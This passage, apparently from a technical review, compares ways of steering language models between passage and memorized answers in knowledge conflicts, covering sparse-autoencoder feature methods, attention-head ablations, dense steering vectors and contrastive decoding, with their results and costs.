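### Why does adding alone work for KPI?

KPI only adds features, and it makes the same edit for every prompt. SpARE failed under either restriction in Zhao and colleagues' ablations. But STA has both restrictions too, and it still reached 61.2% with Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap. Liu and colleagues also describe a fixed vector, although theirs both adds context features and subtracts memory features. The failures in Zhao and colleagues' ablations therefore don't apply to SAE steering in general.

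Zhang and colleagues say they left out removal because it was less effective in early experiments and harder to control. They don't explain why adding alone failed for SpARE, but there are several possible reasons.

The difference between SpARE's and KPI's results may come from the strength of the edit. SpARE's target for each feature is only an average activation, while KPI adds close to the feature's maximum or more, even if the feature is already active. The choice of features may also matter, since SpARE adds many weak ones that may interfere with the strong ones. Running KPI's eight Gemma features at SpARE's strengths, and SpARE's features at KPI's, would help separate these two explanations.

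The results could also differ partly because Zhao and colleagues score all conflict questions, while Zhang and colleagues score only those the model answered from memory. Suppose an edit turned 60% of Llama-3-8B's memory answers on NQ-Swap into context answers but ruined half of the context answers the model already gave. Over all conflict questions, context answers would fall from 42.7% to about 37%, so the edit would look worse than no steering. On the memory questions alone, it would score 60%. KPI does little damage on questions without a conflict, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

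### The same features in both lists

SpARE and KPI select some of the same features. Across its two Gemma settings, KPI selects six features in layers 23 to 25: 116937 and 32901 in layer 23, 76071 in layer 24, and 77008, 39999 and 3118 in layer 25. Zhao and colleagues list all six among SpARE's context features. KPI's other Gemma features are in layers 26 to 28, which SpARE doesn't edit.

The two groups found the same features, but not from independent data. For Gemma and Llama-3-8B, Zhang and colleagues calculated mutual information on samples that Zhao and colleagues had provided. They also used the same score and, for the same model, SAEs of the same width. KPI then chose its features from the top of that ranking, so most of them would be in SpARE's list wherever the two methods edit the same layer. The overlap shows that the ranking is reproducible, but only a new set of questions could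 show whether these six features would rank highest again.

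## What do these features change inside the model?

SpARE and KPI both change a model's answers, but the new answers alone aren't enough to tell how their edits work. The edits could change how the model represents the conflict, which words of the passage it draws on, or little besides the answer. Both papers therefore report measurements taken inside the model after an edit.

### The conflict probe after steering

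Zhao and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B contradicting passages, applied SpARE at layer 15 alone, and then ran the probe that separates contradicting passages from supporting ones. The probe immediately got worse when they steered toward memory, and it got better when they steered toward context. They conclude that steering toward memory weakens the conflict signal and steering toward context strengthens it.

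If the probe kept the weights it had learned on unsteered prompts, the immediate change is simple arithmetic. An edit that adds a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the hidden state shifts the probe's score by a fixed amount:

$$(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\delta})\cdot\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w} + \boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

Suppose a prompt has a score of 2, which the probe converts to an 88% probability of conflict. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{w}$ is −3, the score falls to −1 and the probability to 27%, before any later layer has processed the edit. So the result mainly shows that SpARE's edit overlaps with the probe's direction. The overlap is still informative, because SpARE selects its features on prompts that all contain a conflict, and nothing in that selection requires the features to separate conflict from no conflict.

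The overlap may arise because the model tends to follow the passage when its conflict signal is stronger. Alternatively, the probe may partly detect which answer the model is about to give. A supporting passage leads the model to answer $M$, whereas a contradicting one leads it to answer $C$ more often than $M$. If the probe relies on this difference, steering toward memory could change its output even if the conflict signal stayed the same. Training the probe only on prompts that the model answers with $M$, with both kinds of passage, would remove this cue. If steering still changed that probe's output, the first explanation would be more convincing.

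Zhao and colleagues also measured how concentrated the hidden states were after the edit, using kurtosis:

$$\text{Kurtosis}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ coordinates. For a vector with 100 coordinates and a length of 10, the kurtosis is 1 if half of the coordinates are 1 and half are −1, and about 98 if one coordinate is 10 and the rest are 0.

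Steering toward context made the hidden states more concentrated from layer 19 onwards, and steering toward memory made them less concentrated. Zhao and colleagues found the same difference between context answers and memory answers in layers 20 to 30 of the unsteered model. With steering, the difference appears four layers after the edit, so the added vector alone probably doesn't cause it. After the edit, later layers seem to behave much as they do when the unsteered model uses the same source.

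This is better evidence than the change in the probe, but hidden states might become more concentrated whenever the model answers from the context, whatever method produced that answer. Prompts where SpARE failed to change the answer could test this. If their hidden states also became more concentrated, the edit would be responsible rather than the answer.

### Attention to the passage's answer

Zhang and colleagues looked at whether steering makes the model attend more to the answer in the passage. Each attention block contains several heads. At a given position, a head computes a query vector $\mathbf{q}$ and compares it with a key vector $\mathbf{k}_j$ for each position up to that point. The comparisons become weights that add up to 1:

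$$a_j = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $a_j$ determines how much information the head brings in from position $j$. If three tokens have scores of 1, 0 and 0 before the exponential, the first gets 58% of the attention. Raising its score to 2 increases this to 79%.

KPI edits only the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". The passage comes earlier, so its keys stay the same. Any extra attention to the passage must come from what the edit changes at the colon, chiefly the query.

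Zhang and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with one feature at a time and recorded how each head's attention to the tokens of $C$ changed. They measured these changes in the layer right after the edit and in layer 29, which follows the key layer. They show results for three features.

| Steered feature | Measured in | Attention to the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Key feature in layer 28 | Layer 29 | Rises in most heads |
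| Strong feature in layer 24 | Layer 25 | Falls in many more heads than in layer 29 |
| Strong feature in layer 24 | Layer 29 | Rises in most heads |
| Feature 14451 in layer 28, with high mutual information but a weak effect on answers | Layer 29 | Rises less, and falls in more heads |

The feature in layer 24 directs attention to the answer only after a delay. Zhang and colleagues think it first activates other features, which raise attention a few layers later. They report the same delay for many of the strong features in earlier layers.

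The comparison with the weak feature may be confounded because the size of each edit depended on the feature's highest recorded activation. The larger edit to the key feature may partly explain why that feature raised attention more.

It is also unclear whether the extra attention causes the answer to change or results from that change. By layer 29, an edit made in layer 24 may already have moved the hidden state toward $C$, and heads might then attend to matching words in the passage. A researcher could test this by steering the model while holding its attention weights at their unsteered values. If the answer still changed, the extra attention would not be necessary for the change.

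### One direction in several layers

Zhang and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of features in different layers to find out how the features relate. In each of the other layers, they found the feature whose vector was most similar to that of the key feature in layer 28, then steered with each of these features alone. In the layers next to 28, the vectors were very similar and the steering worked well. Both the similarity and the effect on answers declined in layers further away.

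This pattern probably arises because the residual stream carries directions from one layer to the next, so SAEs trained on neighboring layers can each learn the same one. Zhang and colleagues estimate from the decline that the pattern behind the key feature mainly forms and works in layers 26 to 29, about two thirds of the way through Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. Strong features in earlier layers, such as the one in layer 24, have different directions from the key feature, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that they activate it through more complex computation.

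The range of layers 26 to 29 is rough, because Zhang and colleagues don't give a cutoff for how similar two vectors must be, and their steering results can't locate the pattern precisely. Adding the key feature's own vector also works in earlier layers, so a strong effect at layer 26 doesn't show that the unsteered model uses the direction there. A more direct test would measure how far unsteered hidden states extend along the key feature's vector in each layer, and compare context answers with memory answers.

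The list of Gemma features that Zhao and colleagues published has six matches between feature numbers in different layers, which may be another sign of shared directions. A feature's number is its position in one SAE's dictionary, so features with the same number in different layers should be unrelated. With 401 features spread over six dictionaries of 131,072, chance would produce about half a match. Feature 115174, for example, is a context feature in both layer 30 and layer 31. If the SAEs started training from the same random weights, a shared number could mark a shared direction. But feature 121514 is a memory feature in layer 30 and a context feature in layer 31, so either the numbers are a poor guide or the direction changes its role from one layer to the next. Anyone could check whether the directions match by comparing the decoder vectors, which are public.

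In Llama-3-8B, the conflict probe peaks at layer 14, the probe for the chosen source peaks at layer 16, KPI's key layer is 18, and the difference in concentration starts at layer 19. This order would fit a choice that forms over several layers, as Zhang and colleagues propose. However, they only searched layers 14 to 23 of this model, so KPI could not have found a key layer before layer 14.

### Do particular attention heads make the choice?

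Other researchers explain the choice in terms of attention heads. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, proposed that memory heads promote the memorized answer and context heads promote the passage's answer. According to Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, the resulting method, PH3, identifies both kinds of heads with patching, which swaps activations between runs of a model. It then removes the memory heads to make the model follow the passage, or the context heads to make it rely on memory. Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, also studied attention heads and feed-forward blocks during a conflict.

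Li and colleagues tested whether a head always supports the same source. They multiplied the output of a component $\mathcal{M}$ by a number $\alpha$ and measured the average change in the probability of an answer $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P\big(y\mid x,\ \mathcal{M}\to\alpha\mathcal{M}\big) - P(y\mid x)\right]$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this removes the component. The model was a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, and the questions asked for capital cities. Li and colleagues used three kinds of prompts:

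- A clean prompt has no conflict.
- A substitution prompt states a wrong capital in one sentence and then asks the model to complete the same sentence.
- A coherent conflict supports the wrong capital with a persuasive paragraph.

Removing almost any attention or feed-forward block made the memory answer less likely on clean prompts and more likely on coherent conflicts. Results on substitution prompts were mixed. In only six of the 26 reported layers did removing the attention block make the memory answer more likely on all three kinds of prompts. Removing the feed-forward block did so in one layer.

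Removing single heads also had inconsistent effects. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer on substitution prompts, and what removing them did under coherent conflicts.

| Removed head | Context answer, substitution | Context answer, coherent | Memory answer, substitution | Memory answer, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
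| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Li and colleagues call these context heads. But removing them helps the context answer on substitution prompts, so under the definition of Jin, Cao and colleagues they would be memory heads. The effects of the last two heads reverse between kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues picked the heads for their large effects on one kind, so weaker effects on another were likely, but that wouldn't explain a reversal this large. Li and colleagues conclude that an influential head can support answers from both context and memory, depending on what it receives from earlier layers.

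Li and colleagues also got unexpected results when they removed several heads at once. They ranked the heads whose individual removal helped the memory answer, then removed them together under coherent conflicts. The target answer's probability was 0.03 with no heads removed, 0.12 with the top head removed, 0.24 with the top three and 0.14 with the top ten. Removing a head in an early layer changes what later heads receive, so a removal that helps alone can hurt in combination. Their method, JuICE, is designed to avoid this by running the model twice. It saves the outputs of selected heads in the first run and adds scaled copies of them in the second.

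The head-based and feature-based accounts may describe different parts of one process. A head computes its query from the residual stream, which SpARE and KPI edit. A feature could therefore influence where a head attends, and the head could then add the answer to the stream. This would explain why a head's role depends on its input, and it fits the rise in attention that Zhang and colleagues measured. But they worked with a larger Gemma model and didn't test whether the heads that respond to their features are also the ones whose removal affects the output.

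The reversals also suggest that a context feature that pushes the model toward the passage in one kind of conflict might not do so in another. The overlap between KPI's feature lists for NQ-Swap and Macnoise is mildly reassuring for Gemma, but much less so for Llama-3.1-8B, where it is small.

### What do the features mean?

SpARE and KPI select features using statistics and steering tests, without interpreting what each feature represents. Zhao and colleagues list their Gemma features by number and refer readers to the Neuronpedia database for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues deliberately omit verbal descriptions, arguing that it is very hard to capture a general behavior by looking at the text on which a feature activates.

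Both methods read features at the last token of the prompt, which is always a colon. A feature for following the passage could be active on that colon in thousands of prompts about wars, founders and football seasons, and it would be hard to tell from the surrounding text what those prompts have in common.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value-like features, associated with fixed information such as facts about Paris, from pointer-like features, associated with operations such as copying, whose results depend on the context. A feature for using the passage would have to be pointer-like, since it must help produce "Taiwan" in one prompt and "Patrick Denham" in another.

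Hoang and colleagues examined SAE features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on tasks where the model has to use information in the prompt, though they did not study knowledge conflicts. In the copying task, for example, a phrase of random words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time. They selected features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of examples and consistently active across different sets of prompts. To test whether these features mattered, they set them to zero and compared the results with those from removing other features that were active about as often and as strongly. The table shows accuracy with a TopK SAE on examples the model had previously answered correctly.

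| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching words to labels given in the prompt | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying rules about invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating words | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The effect was weaker in a ReLU SAE, where removing the five copying features left accuracy at 95.7%, while removing random features left it at 98.3%. Still, Hoang and colleagues found that the selected features mattered more than random ones in every task and with all three types of SAE they tested.

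Next, they removed one feature at a time and recorded how the scores for all possible next tokens changed. If $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{-j}$ is the SAE's reconstruction without feature $j$ and $\phi_c$ is the rest of the model's computation in context $c$, the change is

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_j^{(c)} = \phi_c(\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{-j}) - \phi_c(\hat{\mathbf{h}}).$$

Removing a feature subtracts a multiple of its decoder vector from the hidden state in layer 12, so the hidden state always moves along the same line. The effect on the output can still vary because later layers process this change together with the rest of the prompt. Hoang and colleagues measured this variation partly by the average cosine similarity between the changes in token scores in different contexts. An average of 1 means that the scores always shift in the same direction.

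Very few features came close to that. Pointer-like features mostly had diffuse effects, with no clear pattern across contexts. The effects of value-like features more often had some structure, but usually along several directions. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be important to the model without providing a stable direction for steering.

This conclusion needs some care when applied to knowledge conflicts. KPI adds the same vector to every prompt, and more than half of the answers change to the one in the passage. Those answers differ between prompts, so the effect on token scores could be diffuse even though the effect on behavior is consistent. If removing a feature lowers the score of "Taiwan" in one prompt and "Patrick Denham" in another, the two changes might have a similarity near 0, although the feature has the same function in both.

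Looking for words that a feature always promotes is therefore a poor way to find features that make the model follow the passage. It would be more useful to apply Hoang and colleagues' analysis to KPI's eight Gemma features. Diffuse effects centered on each passage's own answer would support the idea that a feature acts like a pointer. A shared direction would suggest something simpler, such as a push toward certain kinds of names.

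### Does the unsteered model use these features?

A feature can correlate with the model's choice between the context and a memorized fact, change that choice when someone edits the feature, or be part of how the unedited model chooses. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs.

Mutual information supports the claim that some features are associated with whether the model answers from the passage or from memory, although differences between the questions may explain part of the relationship. There is also good evidence that editing features can change which source the model uses. SpARE shows that editing sets of features can shift the model toward either source, while Zhang and colleagues show this for single features, but only toward the passage.

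None of this establishes that the unedited model uses these features to choose between the context and a memorized fact. KPI strengthens several features at once by very large amounts, and ordinary prompts may never produce such a combination. Strengthening features enough can change an answer even if the model normally chooses in some other way.

Removing features is a better test because it takes away something the unedited model has. In the experiments on heads, if removing a head makes the context answer more likely, that head was making the answer less likely in the original run, at least on that kind of prompt. For SAE features, the closest equivalent is the version of SpARE that only removes features. But with that version, the model gave neither $C$ nor $M$, so the result doesn't show that the features favor one source.

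A more informative experiment would start with prompts that the model answers from the passage. It would set the context features to zero, but not below, and compare the result with that of removing equally active random features, as Hoang and colleagues did. If the answers switched from $C$ to $M$ only when the context features were removed, the model would probably be relying on them to follow the passage.

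If nothing changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because another circuit could have taken over.

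## Are sparse features better than other ways of steering?

The features that SpARE and KPI edit could be the best tool for changing a model's answers even if the unsteered model doesn't rely on them. The usual argument for SAE features is that single neurons, and directions computed from raw hidden states, mix many concepts. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for using SAEs, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, call edits to raw activations coarse for the same reason. If they are right, steering with a dense direction changes more than the experimenter intends.

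Suppose that 60% of the questions in $D_C$ ask about people, but 40% of those in $D_M$ do. The difference between the two groups' mean hidden states then contains a direction for using the passage, plus 0.2 times the direction that marks a question about a person. At a strength of 5, the edit adds that entire person direction to every prompt's hidden state, even if the question asks for a date. An SAE might give the two concepts separate features, and the experimenter could leave out the one for people.

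The two kinds of vector are closely related, though. If $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the part of a hidden state that the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_C - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_M = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar z_{C,i} - \bar z_{M,i}\right)\mathbf{f}_i + \left(\bar{\mathbf{e}}_C - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_M\right).$$

The dense difference is the sum of every dictionary feature's contribution plus an error term, and an SAE method keeps only some of these terms. Dropping the rest helps if they are mostly irrelevant, but not if the error term contains part of the useful signal or if the method keeps the feature for people, which selecting by mutual information can't rule out.

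### Dense and sparse vectors on the same questions

Liu and colleagues tested sparse and dense steering vectors on NQ-Swap, editing the hidden state after layer 14. A steered answer counts as a success if it uses the passage. One dense baseline, contrastive activation addition (CAA), adds the difference between mean hidden states, and the other adds the direction of a linear probe. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five random seeds. Its last two rows give the range across eight SAE variants, which are four ways of scoring features, each with and without neighbor selection.

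| Steering vector | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 ± 4.0 | 41.1 ± 2.7 |
| CAA | 63.6 ± 3.6 | 60.3 ± 1.4 |
| Probe direction | 65.4 ± 1.6 | 42.4 ± 2.9 |
| Lowest SAE variant | 68.5 ± 3.0 | 58.5 ± 1.9 |
| Highest SAE variant | 71.3 ± 1.8 | 60.1 ± 1.3 |

On Llama-2-7B, every SAE variant beats both dense vectors. The variants lead CAA by 4.9 to 7.7 points. If the five runs are independent, the standard error of these differences is about 2 points, so the smallest lead is suggestive and the largest is unlikely to be chance. On Gemma-2-2B, CAA scores highest, but its lead over the best SAE variant is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 0.9, which is best read as a tie.

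A paired comparison would be more precise. The unsteered Llama-2-7B also varies by 4.0 points between seeds, so much of the variation probably comes from the questions or prompts each seed selects, which would affect every method alike. Liu and colleagues report paired tests only for the effect of neighbor selection.

Two details of the set-up may favor the SAE methods. Liu and colleagues chose the number of features for each method by comparing its success rates with different numbers, and a dense vector has no such setting to adjust. They also don't list the steering strengths, which matter because their SAE vectors weight features differently from CAA, in addition to leaving some out. If a feature has an average activation of 2.0 before context answers and 1.9 before memory answers, it contributes 0.1 times its decoder vector to the dense difference, but 2.0 times that vector in their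 formula.

Still, this is a cleaner comparison of sparse and dense directions than the one in which SpARE beat ActAdd, where only SpARE adapted its edit to each prompt. Here every vector is fixed, and the SAE advantage is a few points on one model and nothing on the other. That advantage may also depend on the task. When Liu and colleagues used the same methods to make text more positive and less toxic, every SAE variant beat CAA on both models, by up to 22 points.

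The probe direction barely works on Gemma-2-2B, although it comes from a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of answers. One possible reason is that weights that are good for detecting a signal don't have to point along it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make this point in *Steering LLMs?* to explain why they treat an SAE's decoder vectors, and not its encoder weights, as its features. Suppose one coordinate contains the choice of source plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But the choice only moves the hidden state along $(1, 0)$, so steering with the probe direction would also change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the choice. This doesn't explain why the probe direction did better than CAA on Llama-2-7B.

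### A single direction that works both ways

The strongest dense alternative to sparse features is from *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, in which Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for one direction in one layer that controls whether a model answers from the passage or from memory.

Their method avoids the main weakness of comparing $D_C$ with $D_M$, which is that the two sets contain different questions. Each prompt has a passage such as "The capital of France is London", a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction. Because they share a topic, a direction that distinguishes them can't be a direction for dates or people. So whether a dense direction mixes in the topic depends on the data used to find it.

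Minder and colleagues first fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples so that it followed both instructions reliably. The examples came from BaseFakepedia, a dataset of false paragraphs about 23 types of fact, such as a country's capital or a product's maker.

To find the layers involved, they next ran both prompts of a pair and copied the outputs of attention blocks at the last token from one run into the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions. However, when they decoded intermediate hidden states into words, the passage's answer remained unlikely until after layer 24. They conclude that layers 12 to 16 encode which source to use, and that later layers retrieve the answer.

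Finally, they trained a vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 at layer 16, with the model's weights frozen. For a prompt with hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ and its partner with hidden state $\mathbf{h}_s$, they replaced only the component along $\mathbf{u}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \left(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t\right)\mathbf{u}$$

Training adjusted $\mathbf{u}$ to make the partner's answer as probable as possible after this swap. The vector was therefore chosen for its effect on answers, unlike a difference of means or a set of features with high mutual information.

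To steer, Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a fixed value:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \left(c - \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h}\right)\mathbf{u}$$

They used $c = 6$ to steer toward the passage and $c = -6$ to steer toward memory. If a prompt's component along $\mathbf{u}$ is 2, the first adds $4\mathbf{u}$ and the second subtracts $8\mathbf{u}$. Like SpARE's edit, this one depends on the prompt and stops at a target, but it needs no SAE.

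Their metric, pair accuracy, counts an item only if the model gives the passage's answer when steered one way and the memorized answer when steered the other way. The fine-tuned model reached 83% with steering, compared with 95% when it received written instructions instead. The same vector also worked in versions of the model that had not been part of its training:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Result with the same vector |
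|---|---|
| Instruction-following, not fine-tuned for this task | 73%, well above its score with written instructions |
| Base model, with ten worked examples | Well above its score with written instructions |
| Base model, no examples | 0% |
| Base model, fine-tuned for this task | Relatively ineffective |

The 73% is the most impressive result, since the model had not been trained on the task. Pair accuracy can't exceed the success rate in either direction, so steering toward memory must have worked at least 73% of the time. SpARE's best result in that direction was 47.5%. But Minder and colleagues used a different model and dataset, and their questions about capitals and well-known products may be easier to answer from memory than real Google queries. No one has compared the two methods on the same questions.

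The vector transfers between versions of one model and also worked on two other datasets, which require an extra step of reasoning or some arithmetic. It doesn't transfer between model families. Minder and colleagues repeated the procedure for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and found a separate direction for each. They also found that steering toward the passage works better when the model can copy the answer from it than when the passage changes only an intermediate step of a calculation.

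KPI's key layer for Llama-3.1-8B was 23, and Minder and colleagues found that neither answer could be switched effectively without layer 24. KPI's features might therefore act late, close to where the model retrieves the answer, while $\mathbf{u}$ acts earlier, on the choice of source. A simple test would be to add $\mathbf{u}$ at layer 16 and check whether KPI's features become more active at layer 23.

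### The wider dispute about SAE steering

Researchers disagree about SAE steering on other tasks too. In the *AxBench* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a model must work a given concept into its response to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 in any category makes the whole score 0. According to the paper's abstract and title, prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and even simple baselines beat SAEs.

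In reply, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu and colleagues had steered with badly chosen features. They propose selecting features by an output score. To compute this score, they amplify a feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check whether the words favored by the feature's decoder vector become more likely. The table shows scores for the instruction-following Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

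| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues ran it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selected features beat the difference of means at both layers and come close to LoRA at layer 20. According to the abstract, the filter produces a two- to threefold improvement, but at layer 31 the rerun without selection had already raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter added only 0.083. The filter also seems to remove concepts whose features fail it, so the SAE scores may cover an easier set of concepts than the other methods' scores.

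Jørgensen and Hansen got a similar result with a different method. They used Stack Exchange posts, which users tag with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B then came close to LoRA for several of the Stack Exchange forums. However, the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues, who measured it on their own concepts. Prompting also did better with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen suggest may be because the tags are simpler. The claim that SAE steering nearly matches LoRA is therefore provisional until someone runs LoRA on the same tags.

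Prompting also outperformed steering in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments. They consider the comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts, but they also describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model and think it is more useful in research than in production.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) reports that steering with a single SAE feature beat steering with a difference of means on mathematical reasoning but only matched it on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. Xie had to reduce the steering strength from token to token to get these results, because constant steering often made the model repeat single words.

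SAEs also have the attraction that people can often interpret their features. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them twice, once by how well a language model could predict when their features activate, and once by their steering scores on the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how far two such rankings agree:

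$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse.

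The link disappeared when Wang, Hu and colleagues kept only the features that were best for steering. They selected these by how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting features this way improved steering scores by an average of 53% over selecting them by output score.

These results only partly apply to knowledge conflicts. The output score measures how much a feature promotes a fixed set of words, which suits a concept such as baseball that has its own vocabulary. A feature for following the passage has no such vocabulary, so it could easily be useful despite a low output score. The change in confidence doesn't require a fixed vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether a feature favors the passage or memory. For conflicts, the closest equivalent is KPI's count of how many answers a feature corrects.

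Prompting also doesn't consistently beat steering when the context conflicts with memorized facts. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B toward answering from the passage on NQ-Swap, prompting with worked examples came within about 4 points of SpARE. Minder and colleagues found that written instructions worked better than steering on a model fine-tuned to follow them, but worse on the model without that fine-tuning.

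### Changing the prediction instead of the hidden state

Contrastive decoding leaves the hidden states alone and changes the scores of the possible next tokens. CAD, one of the baselines for SpARE and KPI, compares predictions with and without the passage, using the same coefficient for every token. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, argue that this is wasteful because a conflict usually affects only the few tokens that contain the answer. Their method therefore calculates a new coefficient $\alpha_t$ for each token:

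$$\mathbf{s}_t = (1+\alpha_t)\,\mathbf{s}_t^{\text{with}} - \alpha_t\,\mathbf{s}_t^{\text{without}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \max\{0.1,\ 1.5\,(0.5\,O_t + 0.3\,S_t + 0.2\,N_t)\}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}_t$ contains the scores for all possible next tokens. The coefficient depends on three signals:

- $O_t$, which they call opposition, measures how much the predicted next tokens differ with and without the passage. It ranges from 0 to 0.69.
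- $S_t$, or shift, is the average distance between the hidden states with and without the passage, after scaling each to length 1 and dividing the result by 10.
- $N_t$, or noise, measures how much the model's prediction changes between its middle layer and its last layer. It ranges from 0 to 1.

The table shows how often, in percent, models gave the context's answer to the conflict questions in NQ-Swap. AdaCAD is a version of CAD that sets its coefficient according to how far the two predictions diverge.

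| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 66.8 | 70.2 |
| CAD | 75.5 | 81.6 |
| AdaCAD | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| FIDES | 81.7 | 88.2 |

FIDES also had the highest score in the other settings that Yu and colleagues tested, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is far larger than any model in the SAE experiments on conflicts.

The 81.7% for Llama-2-7B isn't comparable to the 71.3% for the best SAE variant in Liu and colleagues' table, because Yu and colleagues used the chat version of the model and told it to answer "using only the references listed above". Before any intervention, their model gave the passage's answer 66.8% of the time, compared with 38.1% for Liu and colleagues' model. That 66.8% is already slightly higher than the result for Liu and colleagues' dense CAA vector.

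The only indirect comparison favors sparse features. Zhang and colleagues tested questions that models had answered from memory despite the passage. CAD never scored above 23% on these questions, while SpARE scored between 43% and 70%. FIDES beats CAD by less than 7 points on NQ-Swap with both Llama models, so it would need to beat CAD by much more on these questions to match SpARE. Yu and colleagues did not test SpARE or KPI.

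Some of their numbers also don't fit their explanation of why FIDES works. For Llama-3-8B, they report that answer tokens have an average opposition of 0.58, an average shift of 0.08 and an average coefficient of 0.84. Even with noise at its maximum of 1, the formula would give a coefficient of only 0.77. Shift adds less than 0.04 to the coefficient on these tokens, yet removing it supposedly lowers the score from 88.2% to 82.2%. In a separate test on a subset of questions, reducing the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.0, a much larger change, lowered the score by less than 2 points.

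The average coefficient over all tokens is also higher on questions without a conflict (0.51) than in the token breakdown for NQ-Swap (about 0.35), although the method should intervene more when there is a conflict. The success rates may still be right, but the claim that the three signals locate the conflict should be checked against the code.

### What each method costs

The SAEs for SpARE take a lot of compute to train, while FIDES needs no training but slows down every answer.

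| Method | Before use | While answering |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | Run the model on a set of sorted prompts | Add one vector |
| Single direction of Minder and colleagues | Fine-tune the model, search its layers, train one vector | Adjust one component |
| SpARE on Llama-2-7B | Train four SAEs, about 300 A100 hours each | Run part of four SAEs on one token |
| KPI on Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 A100 hours, using public SAEs | Add one vector in each of a few layers |
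| FIDES | Nothing beyond a one-time calibration | About twice the time per token |

SAEs are also large. Each of the four for Llama-2-7B has 4,096 inputs and 131,072 features, so its encoder and decoder have 537 million weights each. Together, the four SAEs have about 4.3 billion weights, more than half as many as the model itself. Once KPI has chosen its features, it no longer needs the SAEs, because it adds the same vector at a given layer on every prompt, as CAA does. SpARE still needs the encoder weights of its selected features, because it computes their activations on every prompt.

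FIDES has to run the model twice for each token, once with the passage and once without. On Llama-3-8B, FIDES raised the time per token from 31.4 to 64.5 milliseconds. CAD, which also runs the model twice, took 59.6 milliseconds, so most of the extra time comes from the second run.

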